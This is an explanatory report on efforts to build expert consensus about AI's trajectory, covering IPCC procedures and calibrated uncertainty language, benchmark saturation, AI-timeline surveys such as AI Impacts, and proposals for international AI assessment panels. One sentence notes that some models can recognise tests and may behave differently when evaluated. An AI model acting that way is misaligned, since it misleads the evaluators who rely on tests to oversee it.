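# Building scientific consensus on where AI is heading: shared definitions, research agendas and international assessments

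## What a scientific assessment is and why AI is hard to assess

Since 2018, governments, international organisations and groups of researchers have tried to establish what experts on artificial intelligence (AI) agree about: what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and where the technology is heading. These efforts include surveys, expert panels, shared definitions and lists of research priorities. The most elaborate are scientific assessments, in which appointed experts review existing research so that governments can base decisions on it. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has assessed climate science since 1988, and many people have called for a similar body for AI.

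The AI trajectory is the path AI capabilities may take over the coming years, including how fast they advance and where they might stop. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes chatbots, image generators and AI agents (systems that act on a computer with little supervision) in this category. It also includes models that predict the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt these models to many uses. The report is the second edition of an assessment that governments called for at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit.

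A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems, such as a fixed set of graduate-level science questions or of office tasks in a simulated workplace. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate. In late 2025, the best systems had a horizon in software work of just over two hours at 50%, but only 25 minutes at 80%.

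### How an assessment differs from a paper, a survey and a statement

A scientific assessment evaluates existing evidence, whereas a research paper reports new evidence. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, stresses that the IPCC evaluates existing knowledge and conducts no research of its own. IPCC authors judge how strongly the studies agree and where more research is needed.

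A survey collects and counts individual opinions. Respondents need not see the same evidence or answer one another's arguments, and the result is a spread of views. An assessment's writers have to discuss the evidence until they agree on a common text, and show what that text is based on. An advocacy statement starts from a demand, and the people who sign it support that demand. The IPCC, by contrast, aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and Bengio and colleagues likewise make no policy recommendations.

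Bommasani (2025), an AI policy researcher at Stanford, defines consensus in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* as general agreement among experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence that accumulates over time. In practice, a consensus statement is one that nearly all members of a defined expert group accept, even if few of them would have worded it that way. Bommasani separates generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. A synthesis can record existing agreement without producing any. On this view, the first International AI Safety Report was the best synthesis available, but AI still had no real mechanism for forming consensus. The IPCC both synthesises evidence and forms consensus, since its authors meet repeatedly and argue towards a shared position without voting.

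### The IPCC procedure

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, member governments then decide whether the report should go ahead and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments therefore decide which questions the report will address before any author starts work.

Next, governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the scientists who lead the IPCC and its working groups) nominate authors. The Bureau selects from the nominees, looking for a range of expertise, a balance of gender and region, and a mix of newcomers and people who have written for the IPCC before. The authors form three working groups, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it.

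The drafts then go through several rounds of review, which the IPCC (2024) describes in a factsheet:

1. Outside experts comment on a first draft. Any interested expert may register.
2. Authors revise the text and add a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, a short version for governments. Experts and governments comment on both at the same time.
3. Authors prepare final drafts, and governments send written comments on the summary.

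Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies along with the finished report. Review Editors, at least two per chapter, check that authors consider the comments properly and that the text reflects genuine differences of view in the literature. Reviewers sent 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment Report, which appeared between 2021 and 2023.

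Finally, government delegates review the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the authors. In a second factsheet, the IPCC (2024) reserves the word "approval" for this step. Governments only "accept" the long underlying chapters, without discussing each line. Authors may then change those chapters only to correct minor points or to make them consistent with the approved summary. Bommasani notes that the scientists can veto any wording that misrepresents the science.

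Line-by-line approval is slow, but it gives governments a stake in the result. Once they have agreed to a sentence, they cannot easily dispute it in later climate negotiations. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, based partly on observation of IPCC meetings, adds that governments' sense of ownership builds from the first decision to produce a report. Their involvement also exposes the work to politics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, but that policymakers ignore findings produced in complete isolation from them.

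The whole cycle takes years, and each completed cycle has taken longer than the one before. The dates below come from Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), an explainer by a climate news site.

| Assessment cycle | Start | Synthesis report | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | September 1997 | September 2001 | 4 years |
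| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | 2029 (planned) | about 6 years |

The Covid-19 pandemic and an unusually large number of reports lengthened the sixth cycle. In the seventh, governments cannot agree when the three working groups should publish. Dozens of countries want all three volumes in 2028, in time for a scheduled review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, argue that developing countries need more time to prepare and review them. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but also legitimate concern about inclusion. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, after six in-person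 meetings without a deal, governments agreed a budget for 2027 and postponed the timetable decision to a meeting in March.

### Calibrated language

Words such as "probably" mean different things to different readers. IPCC authors therefore use calibrated language, a fixed set of terms for degrees of certainty, each with a stated meaning. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood.

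Authors base their confidence in a finding on the evidence and the level of agreement. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to set confidence at very low, low, medium, high or very high. No formula converts the ratings into a confidence level, although more evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two ratings and assign no confidence level.

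Likelihood expresses a probability, which may come from statistics, models or expert judgement.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Confidence is different from probability. For example, assessors can have very high confidence that a coin known to be fair is about as likely as not to land heads, but if nobody has examined the coin, they should say that the evidence is limited. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, and they allow likelihood terms only where confidence is high or very high.

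They also require a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors reached each key judgement. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. One remedy is for each author to write down a personal estimate before the group discusses it.

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, points out that the IPCC had not updated its framework for expressing uncertainty since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted the calibrated terms in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report and found the tone "remarkably conservative", with medium confidence on average, even though scientists in the field overwhelmingly agree on the main point. Bommasani reports a related worry that authors seeking consensus favour central estimates and play down extreme outcomes.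 In their guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues did encourage authors to report on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. The worry about extreme outcomes applies especially to AI, because experts disagree most about its extreme risks.

### What makes AI different

AI changes too fast for any IPCC-style cycle to follow. A seven-year cycle ending in 2026 would have started in 2019, about three years before the release of ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues worked much faster, publishing a report in February 2026 that covered evidence from before December 2025, but they still describe reviews such as their own as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". An annual report also cannot go through as many rounds of review as the IPCC's long cycles allow.

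Much of the evidence about AI is also private. IPCC assessments give priority to peer-reviewed literature, but AI developers disclose only part of what they know about their training data, safety problems and internal test results, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than those they offer to the public, so outside researchers are usually studying models behind the frontier. Few can check results by building a comparable model, since that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The quantity of published research does not make up for this. Bommasani notes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet basic information about what people use AI models for remained scarce.

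AI benchmarks can become less informative over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest observed. It measures saturation with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. A value near 1 means that the gap is much smaller than its uncertainty.

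Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately discount large tests by using the square root of the number of questions, so this test counts as if it had 100. The uncertainty of the gap is then about four percentage points, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which they class as high saturation. Without the discount, the two-point gap would be much larger than its uncertainty.

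By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied showed high or very high saturation. The exact share should be treated with caution, because when they removed the discount, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, although the ranking changed little. Age seems to matter less than one might expect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, reports no statistically significant difference between the saturation rates of benchmarks older than five years (54.5%) and those younger than two (42.9%). When every leading model does well on a valid test, saturation may simply mean that AI has mastered the task.

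An unsaturated benchmark can still be misleading. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in real use. Some models were trained on the test questions, and some can distinguish a test from ordinary use and may behave differently when tested.

The greatest difficulty is that the main policy questions concern systems that do not yet exist. Climate scientists also make statements about the future, but AI researchers cannot always predict what abilities a new model will gain from training. Few projections cover areas outside software engineering. AI systems may also speed up the research that produces their successors, which could create a feedback loop. Under the rules of Mastrandrea and colleagues, authors should assign no confidence level when they understand the underlying processes poorly. This would apply to many statements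 about AI in 2030. Governments may still have to decide before better evidence arrives, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

### What people may agree on

People who say that "experts agree" about AI may mean that they agree on what researchers have observed, what the observations mean or what will happen next. Experts can agree most easily on observations. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. People with very different views of AI can accept that result if they trust the test conditions.

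Interpreting the evidence is harder. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster, and one in which experienced programmers were 19% slower on complex tasks but believed that the AI had made them more productive. Two economists could accept all of these figures and still disagree about how useful AI is in ordinary work, because they differ on which tasks and workers are typical.

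Experts can agree on what has been observed and what it means but still disagree about where AI is heading. Bengio and colleagues think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, and they find "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". An expert who expects a shortage of energy or data may interpret today's test results the same way as one who expects AI to automate research. Bommasani argues that experts with different forecasts can still agree on how to reduce the uncertainty, for instance through better measurement, even when some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others regard it as an important but normal technology.

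## Early expert panels and surveys, 2009 to 2023

AI researchers began to assess where their field was heading well before governments asked them to. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures. Its members, mostly academic computer scientists, met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

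Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman summarised the discussions in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2009). Members were generally sceptical that AI would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever better successors, or that people would lose control of it on a large scale. They still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. The report gives no dates or probabilities.

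Horvitz wanted such reviews to continue, and in 2014 he and his wife, Mary Horvitz, endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University. A standing committee appoints a new panel about every five years. The first panel considered how AI might affect transport, health care, education and five other areas of life in a typical North American city. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), Stone, Brooks and colleagues found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity. Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, and they thought it unlikely that anyone would soon.

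For the second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the committee gave Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues 12 standing questions that later panels can also answer, so readers can compare the answers over time. The questions cover the most important recent advances, the most pressing dangers, what governments should do and the prospects for more general AI. On that last question, the panel judged that the field was still far from fully general systems, but it saw progress in learning without human-labelled data, learning many kinds of task without extensive retraining and applying skills from one task to another. OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after this report, and a third report followed in 2026.

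Neither of the first two Stanford panels put a date on human-level AI. For dates, people turned to surveys.

### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Polls of AI researchers date back to at least the early 1970s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions one from that time in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

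Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) rather than "human-level intelligence", a phrase many researchers disliked. They defined HLMI as a system able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist.

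| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
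| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians. The overall 50% date is 2040, even though three of the four groups gave 2048 or later, because the general intelligence conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers. People who attend such conferences usually believe general AI is a realistic research goal. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected to the sample for this reason and pointed out that only the 29 most-cited authors counted as leading experts.

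Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, replied that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more responses, too few to reveal much. They also left answers of "never" out of the medians. Because 28 people gave that answer to the 90% question, the published date is earlier than it would be if those answers counted. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion and were not offering well-founded predictions.

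### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has since run a larger series of surveys led by Katja Grace. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. This gave them a clearly defined group of experts who weren't selected for their interest in general AI.

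They also made the definition of HLMI much stricter, requiring unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller, randomly chosen group answered a different question about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern what is technically feasible, and companies might take much longer to adopt the machines.

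The group repeated the survey in 2022 and in October 2023. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew its pool from six publication venues, up from two.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
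| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 does not seem to explain the shift, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that sample held much the same views as the other respondents.

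Some forecasts moved later between 2016 and 2023, including the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving. In the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later.

Other surveys are hard to compare with these. For example, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked in 2019 when machines would outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). That standard is easier to meet than one covering every task and harder to meet than one covering most professions. The closest match is Walsh's 2017 survey, which used almost the same question as the 2016 one. Grace and colleagues report that its median forecast was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts.

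### From individual answers to one curve

The headline dates from AI Impacts are not the dates that a typical researcher gave. The group calculates them in three steps.

1. Each respondent supplies three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. A respondent might see a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
2. The analysts fit a smooth curve F to these points, giving that person's probability for every year. They use the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero and rises towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. The analysts choose the pair that makes the sum of (p − F(t))² over the three points as small as possible, where p is the probability that the person gave for t years ahead. In this example, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years come close, with values of 10%, 50% and 88%.
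3. For each year, they take the mean of all the individual probabilities. The headline date is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the 2023 data to test how much these choices matter. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it often cannot pass through three points. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were very poor, but most were acceptable, so replacing the gamma distribution with more flexible curves barely changed the average.

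The averaging step matters more. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 2%, 10% and 90%, their mean is 34% but their median is 10%. A confident minority can therefore pull the mean curve up in the early years, and a doubtful minority can hold it down later. Adamczewski preferred the median, mainly for convenience, but had very little confidence that it was better.

Müller and Bostrom's estimate of 2040 is the median of the years that respondents named, and it refers to an easier milestone than the AI Impacts dates do. Comparing them therefore does not show how expert opinion changed between 2013 and 2016.

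### How the wording changed the answers

In the AI Impacts surveys, a random half of respondents named the years when the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Someone with settled views should give matching answers to both. But in 2023, the combined curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for people who named years, and after 34 years for people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

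The gap between HLMI and full automation is larger still, at 69 years in 2023. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupations would remain out of reach. Random assignment also means that the two groups of respondents should be alike. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes:

- People asked about full automation first considered four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher) and then named one that might be among the last to go. Thinking through examples may have made them more cautious.
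- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work.
- Some may have pictured companies actually replacing their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

They could not establish which of these was responsible. In a third approach, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered during their time in it, and extended that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI, compared with 93 for full automation.

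The choice of question affects what the public hears. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported either date, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. To prevent such selective reporting, Adamczewski pooled the two questions with equal weight and took the median, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A weakness of this method is that the two sets of answers may not be about the same event.

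### How far apart the answers fell

A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagreed. The table below uses the 2023 answers as Adamczewski reports them, before curve fitting. The middle 70% of answers fall between the low and high columns.

| Question | Low (15th percentile) | Median | High (85th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of full automation | 20 | 70 | 200 |
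| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of full automation within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

The first and third rows again show the effect of wording. People asked to name a year typically put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while people asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years typically said only 30%. On full automation, answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so the average describes a view that few people held.

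The published graphs can make researchers seem to agree more than they do, because a narrow band surrounds the average curve. That band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it shrank in 2023 only because more people answered. Researchers may also underestimate the disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

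Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Citation counts and seniority did not predict the answers. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents as a group.

### Criticisms and replies

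Most people who received the 2023 survey did not answer it. Critics worry that researchers who fear AI were more likely to respond. Such a bias would matter most for the survey's best-known result, that the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents received $50 and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the figure, although it is weaker evidence about the forecast dates.

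Grace and colleagues also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who did not respond. People working in industry, some of whom see new systems before anyone else, were 61% as likely to answer as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. People in Asia were also less likely to answer. Since those who studied there expected HLMI sooner, this probably made the overall forecast date slightly later. AI Impacts accepts that some bias remains.

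Building AI is also a different skill from forecasting it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that nobody can have a track record in predicting an event that has never happened. Grace and colleagues conceded in 2017 that experts in politics forecast less accurately than simple extrapolation. But they argued that technology often improves more regularly than politics changes, that averaged forecasts usually beat individual ones, and that the shorter-term milestones would let people check the forecasters later. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini make the more basic objection that disputes about whether AI will transform society rest largely on beliefs about history and technological change, on which computer scientists have no special authority.

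Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of shorter-term forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, but both groups underestimated progress. Forecasting tournaments and repeated panels have begun to build the track records that one-off surveys lack.

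AI Impacts largely accepts the criticism that the answers are inconsistent. Grace and colleagues write that small changes in wording have large effects on the answers, which suggests that even the averages are not an accurate guide. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI fell almost a millionfold after the graduates saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that the same would happen with AI researchers, since those who have thought most about the risks tend to give higher numbers. More broadly, Grace argues that governments already act on guesses about AI, so it helps to know what many informed people think, provided that readers treat the numbers as rough estimates.

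AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", but its blog still listed none in May 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That finding concerns what researchers want to happen, so it cannot update the 2023 dates.

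## Proposals for an international panel on AI, 2018 to 2024

In March 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed an international panel that might give governments an agreed account of the evidence on AI, which surveys could not. Three months later, in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, called for an "international study group" on AI. They modelled it on the IPCC and by December had named it the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence.

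The proposed mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, was very broad, covering technology, the economy, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity. The panel would "conduct analysis in order to guide AI policy development" and write reports and assessments when its members asked for them, rather than in regular cycles like the IPCC's. Countries joining the panel would also commit to a list of values, including human rights and democracy, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

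Miailhe (2018), who co-founded the think tank The Future Society, was an early supporter of the panel. In *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, Miailhe hoped that it would build "a solid base of facts and benchmarks" for measuring progress, but also expected trouble with sources, because much writing about AI is never peer reviewed and ranges from reports by national academies to fear-mongering.

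### From panel to partnership

By May 2019, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest in the panel. Canada and France planned to launch it that summer at the G7 summit in Biarritz, but the United States, alone in the G7, would not join. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, said the panel "could be too heavy-handed" and might stifle the technology (Simonite, 2020, *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*). She also thought it would duplicate work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries whose AI principles the US had already endorsed.

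Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, replied that democracies needed common rules to avoid Chinese-style AI surveillance at home. Both sides argued about the panel as if it were a regulator, although its advice would not have been binding.

The US reversed its position in May 2020 and agreed to join. Michael Kratsios, its chief technology officer, described the body as an important check on China's approach to AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*. By then the body was called the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) attributes the change of name to US membership, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. But Simonite was already using the new name in January, before the US agreed to join, so the change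 may have been a concession to bring the US in.

GPAI began work in June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union as members. Its stated aim was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy", as the news service Science Business reported in *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chaired GPAI's working group on responsible AI.

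### Why GPAI ran projects

GPAI's members and experts never agreed on its purpose. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The US and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere, in bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools to carry it out. According to Brookings, this frustrated the experts and produced few useful results. Working groups took up separate issues, such as data governance and the future of work. The 2018 mandate had not required a regular review of the whole field, and the founding governments did not add one.

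Its structure added to these problems. Two centres, in Montreal and Paris, ran the working groups and organised the wider expert group that was supposed to act as an IPCC for AI. Other members felt that Canada and France were in charge, and found it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, so budgets were uncertain and staff kept leaving. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Regular assessments probably depend on stable funding even more than separate projects do, since a late or missing edition breaks the series.

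The OECD, meanwhile, was producing a definition of AI, a classification scheme and a system for tracking AI incidents. On 3 July 2024, ministers meeting in India announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's work on AI. The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) lists lower costs and less duplication among the reasons, which are close to Parker's complaint four years earlier. Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote the Brookings account, had previously headed the OECD directorate responsible for AI, which may have influenced his favourable view of the merger.

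The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and brought together 44 countries as equals. It still works mainly through projects. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, its more than 500 experts give technical advice and do research, while centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo help test and pilot projects.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The release of ChatGPT revived interest in a body focused on assessment. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, which would convene experts to assess subjects ranging from dangerous capabilities to the use of AI in sustainable development.

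A narrower plan came from the technology industry in October. In the newspaper article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued that lawmakers did not understand AI well enough to regulate it (Suleyman, 2023). They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, run by scientists rather than diplomats or political appointees, to tell governments which models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years.

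Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the design in more detail. The panel would estimate when AI might reach particular milestones and help create internationally recognised benchmarks. Companies would share detailed information with the panel, which would protect their intellectual property. It would have no regulatory powers. The seven signatories left funding and governance for further discussion. Two of them, Suleyman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran companies whose models the panel would assess, so the panel's independence from industry would have needed careful protection.

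Within a week, governments at the Bletchley Park summit had commissioned the assessment that became the International AI Safety Report. Its first mandate lasted only a year, and the United Nations was considering a panel of its own. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on what should come next. From it came Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, who concluded that no single body could be fast, rigorous, comprehensive and acceptable to every government. They recommended two reports:

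- a UN report every few years on a wide range of AI risks and benefits, which governments and scientists would produce together, as at the IPCC
- an independent report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, under the editorial control of academics

Three hosts were considered for the independent report. The new network of government AI safety institutes had technical knowledge but included few countries. The OECD had long experience of producing annual reports, but its 38 members were mostly wealthy and Western-aligned, and China was unlikely to take part as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, was more independent and inclusive but had less secure funding.

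In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (April 2025), Morse, Trager and Lall tried to combine the two approaches in a single UN panel. An expert committee would write an annual report, and a council of 40 elected member states would vote on it.

### How the designs compare

| | Panel on AI Safety (2023) | UN report (2024) | Independent report (2024) | UN panel with a state council (2025) |
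|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice of experts** | Left open | IPCC model, in which governments nominate | Left open | UN Secretary-General proposes, council approves |
| **Government approval of the text** | No | Yes | No, but governments may endorse the questions | Yes, by two-thirds vote |
| **Frequency** | "Regularly" | Every few years | At least yearly | Yearly, with updates every six months |
| **Scope** | Safety and security | Wide range of risks and benefits | Risks of advanced AI | Capabilities, risks, impacts, access and development |

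Governments are more likely to trust a report if they helped choose its writers, and open nominations can bring in experts whom a small organising team would overlook. However, governments may nominate people who share their politics. Independent selection reduces that risk, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the experts.

Industry researchers know the most about the newest systems but also have the most to gain from a favourable report. Morse and colleagues would bar anyone currently working for a company or government from the main committee. Each working group of 15 to 20 people could still include up to three experts with industry ties, and companies would have an advisory council.

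When governments negotiate and approve a report's text, they gain a stake in the result, and their officials learn the science and meet the scientists. The drawbacks, as at the IPCC, are delay and the risk that politics will dilute the findings. Pouget and colleagues think the risk is greatest where the evidence is most uncertain, for example when authors assign probabilities to future scenarios. That is a serious problem for a report on where AI is heading, and it is why they would leave forecasting to the independent report.

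The UN's committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, issues its reports without government approval. Governments supply data and comment on drafts, and the General Assembly acknowledges the finished reports. This works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) point out that the committee depends on other bodies to act on its findings, and that only 31 countries can take part.

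Morse and colleagues proposed that the experts' wording stand unless two-thirds of the council (27 of 40 states) voted to change it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent. The final report would also need a two-thirds majority, so 14 states acting together could block it.

Annual reports keep up with AI better than an IPCC-style cycle, but they leave less time for review, translation and participation by countries with few AI specialists. The IPCC's biodiversity counterpart falls in between, with three-year cycles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. To save time, Morse and colleagues propose that working groups publish every six months, so that the annual report could start from finished material.

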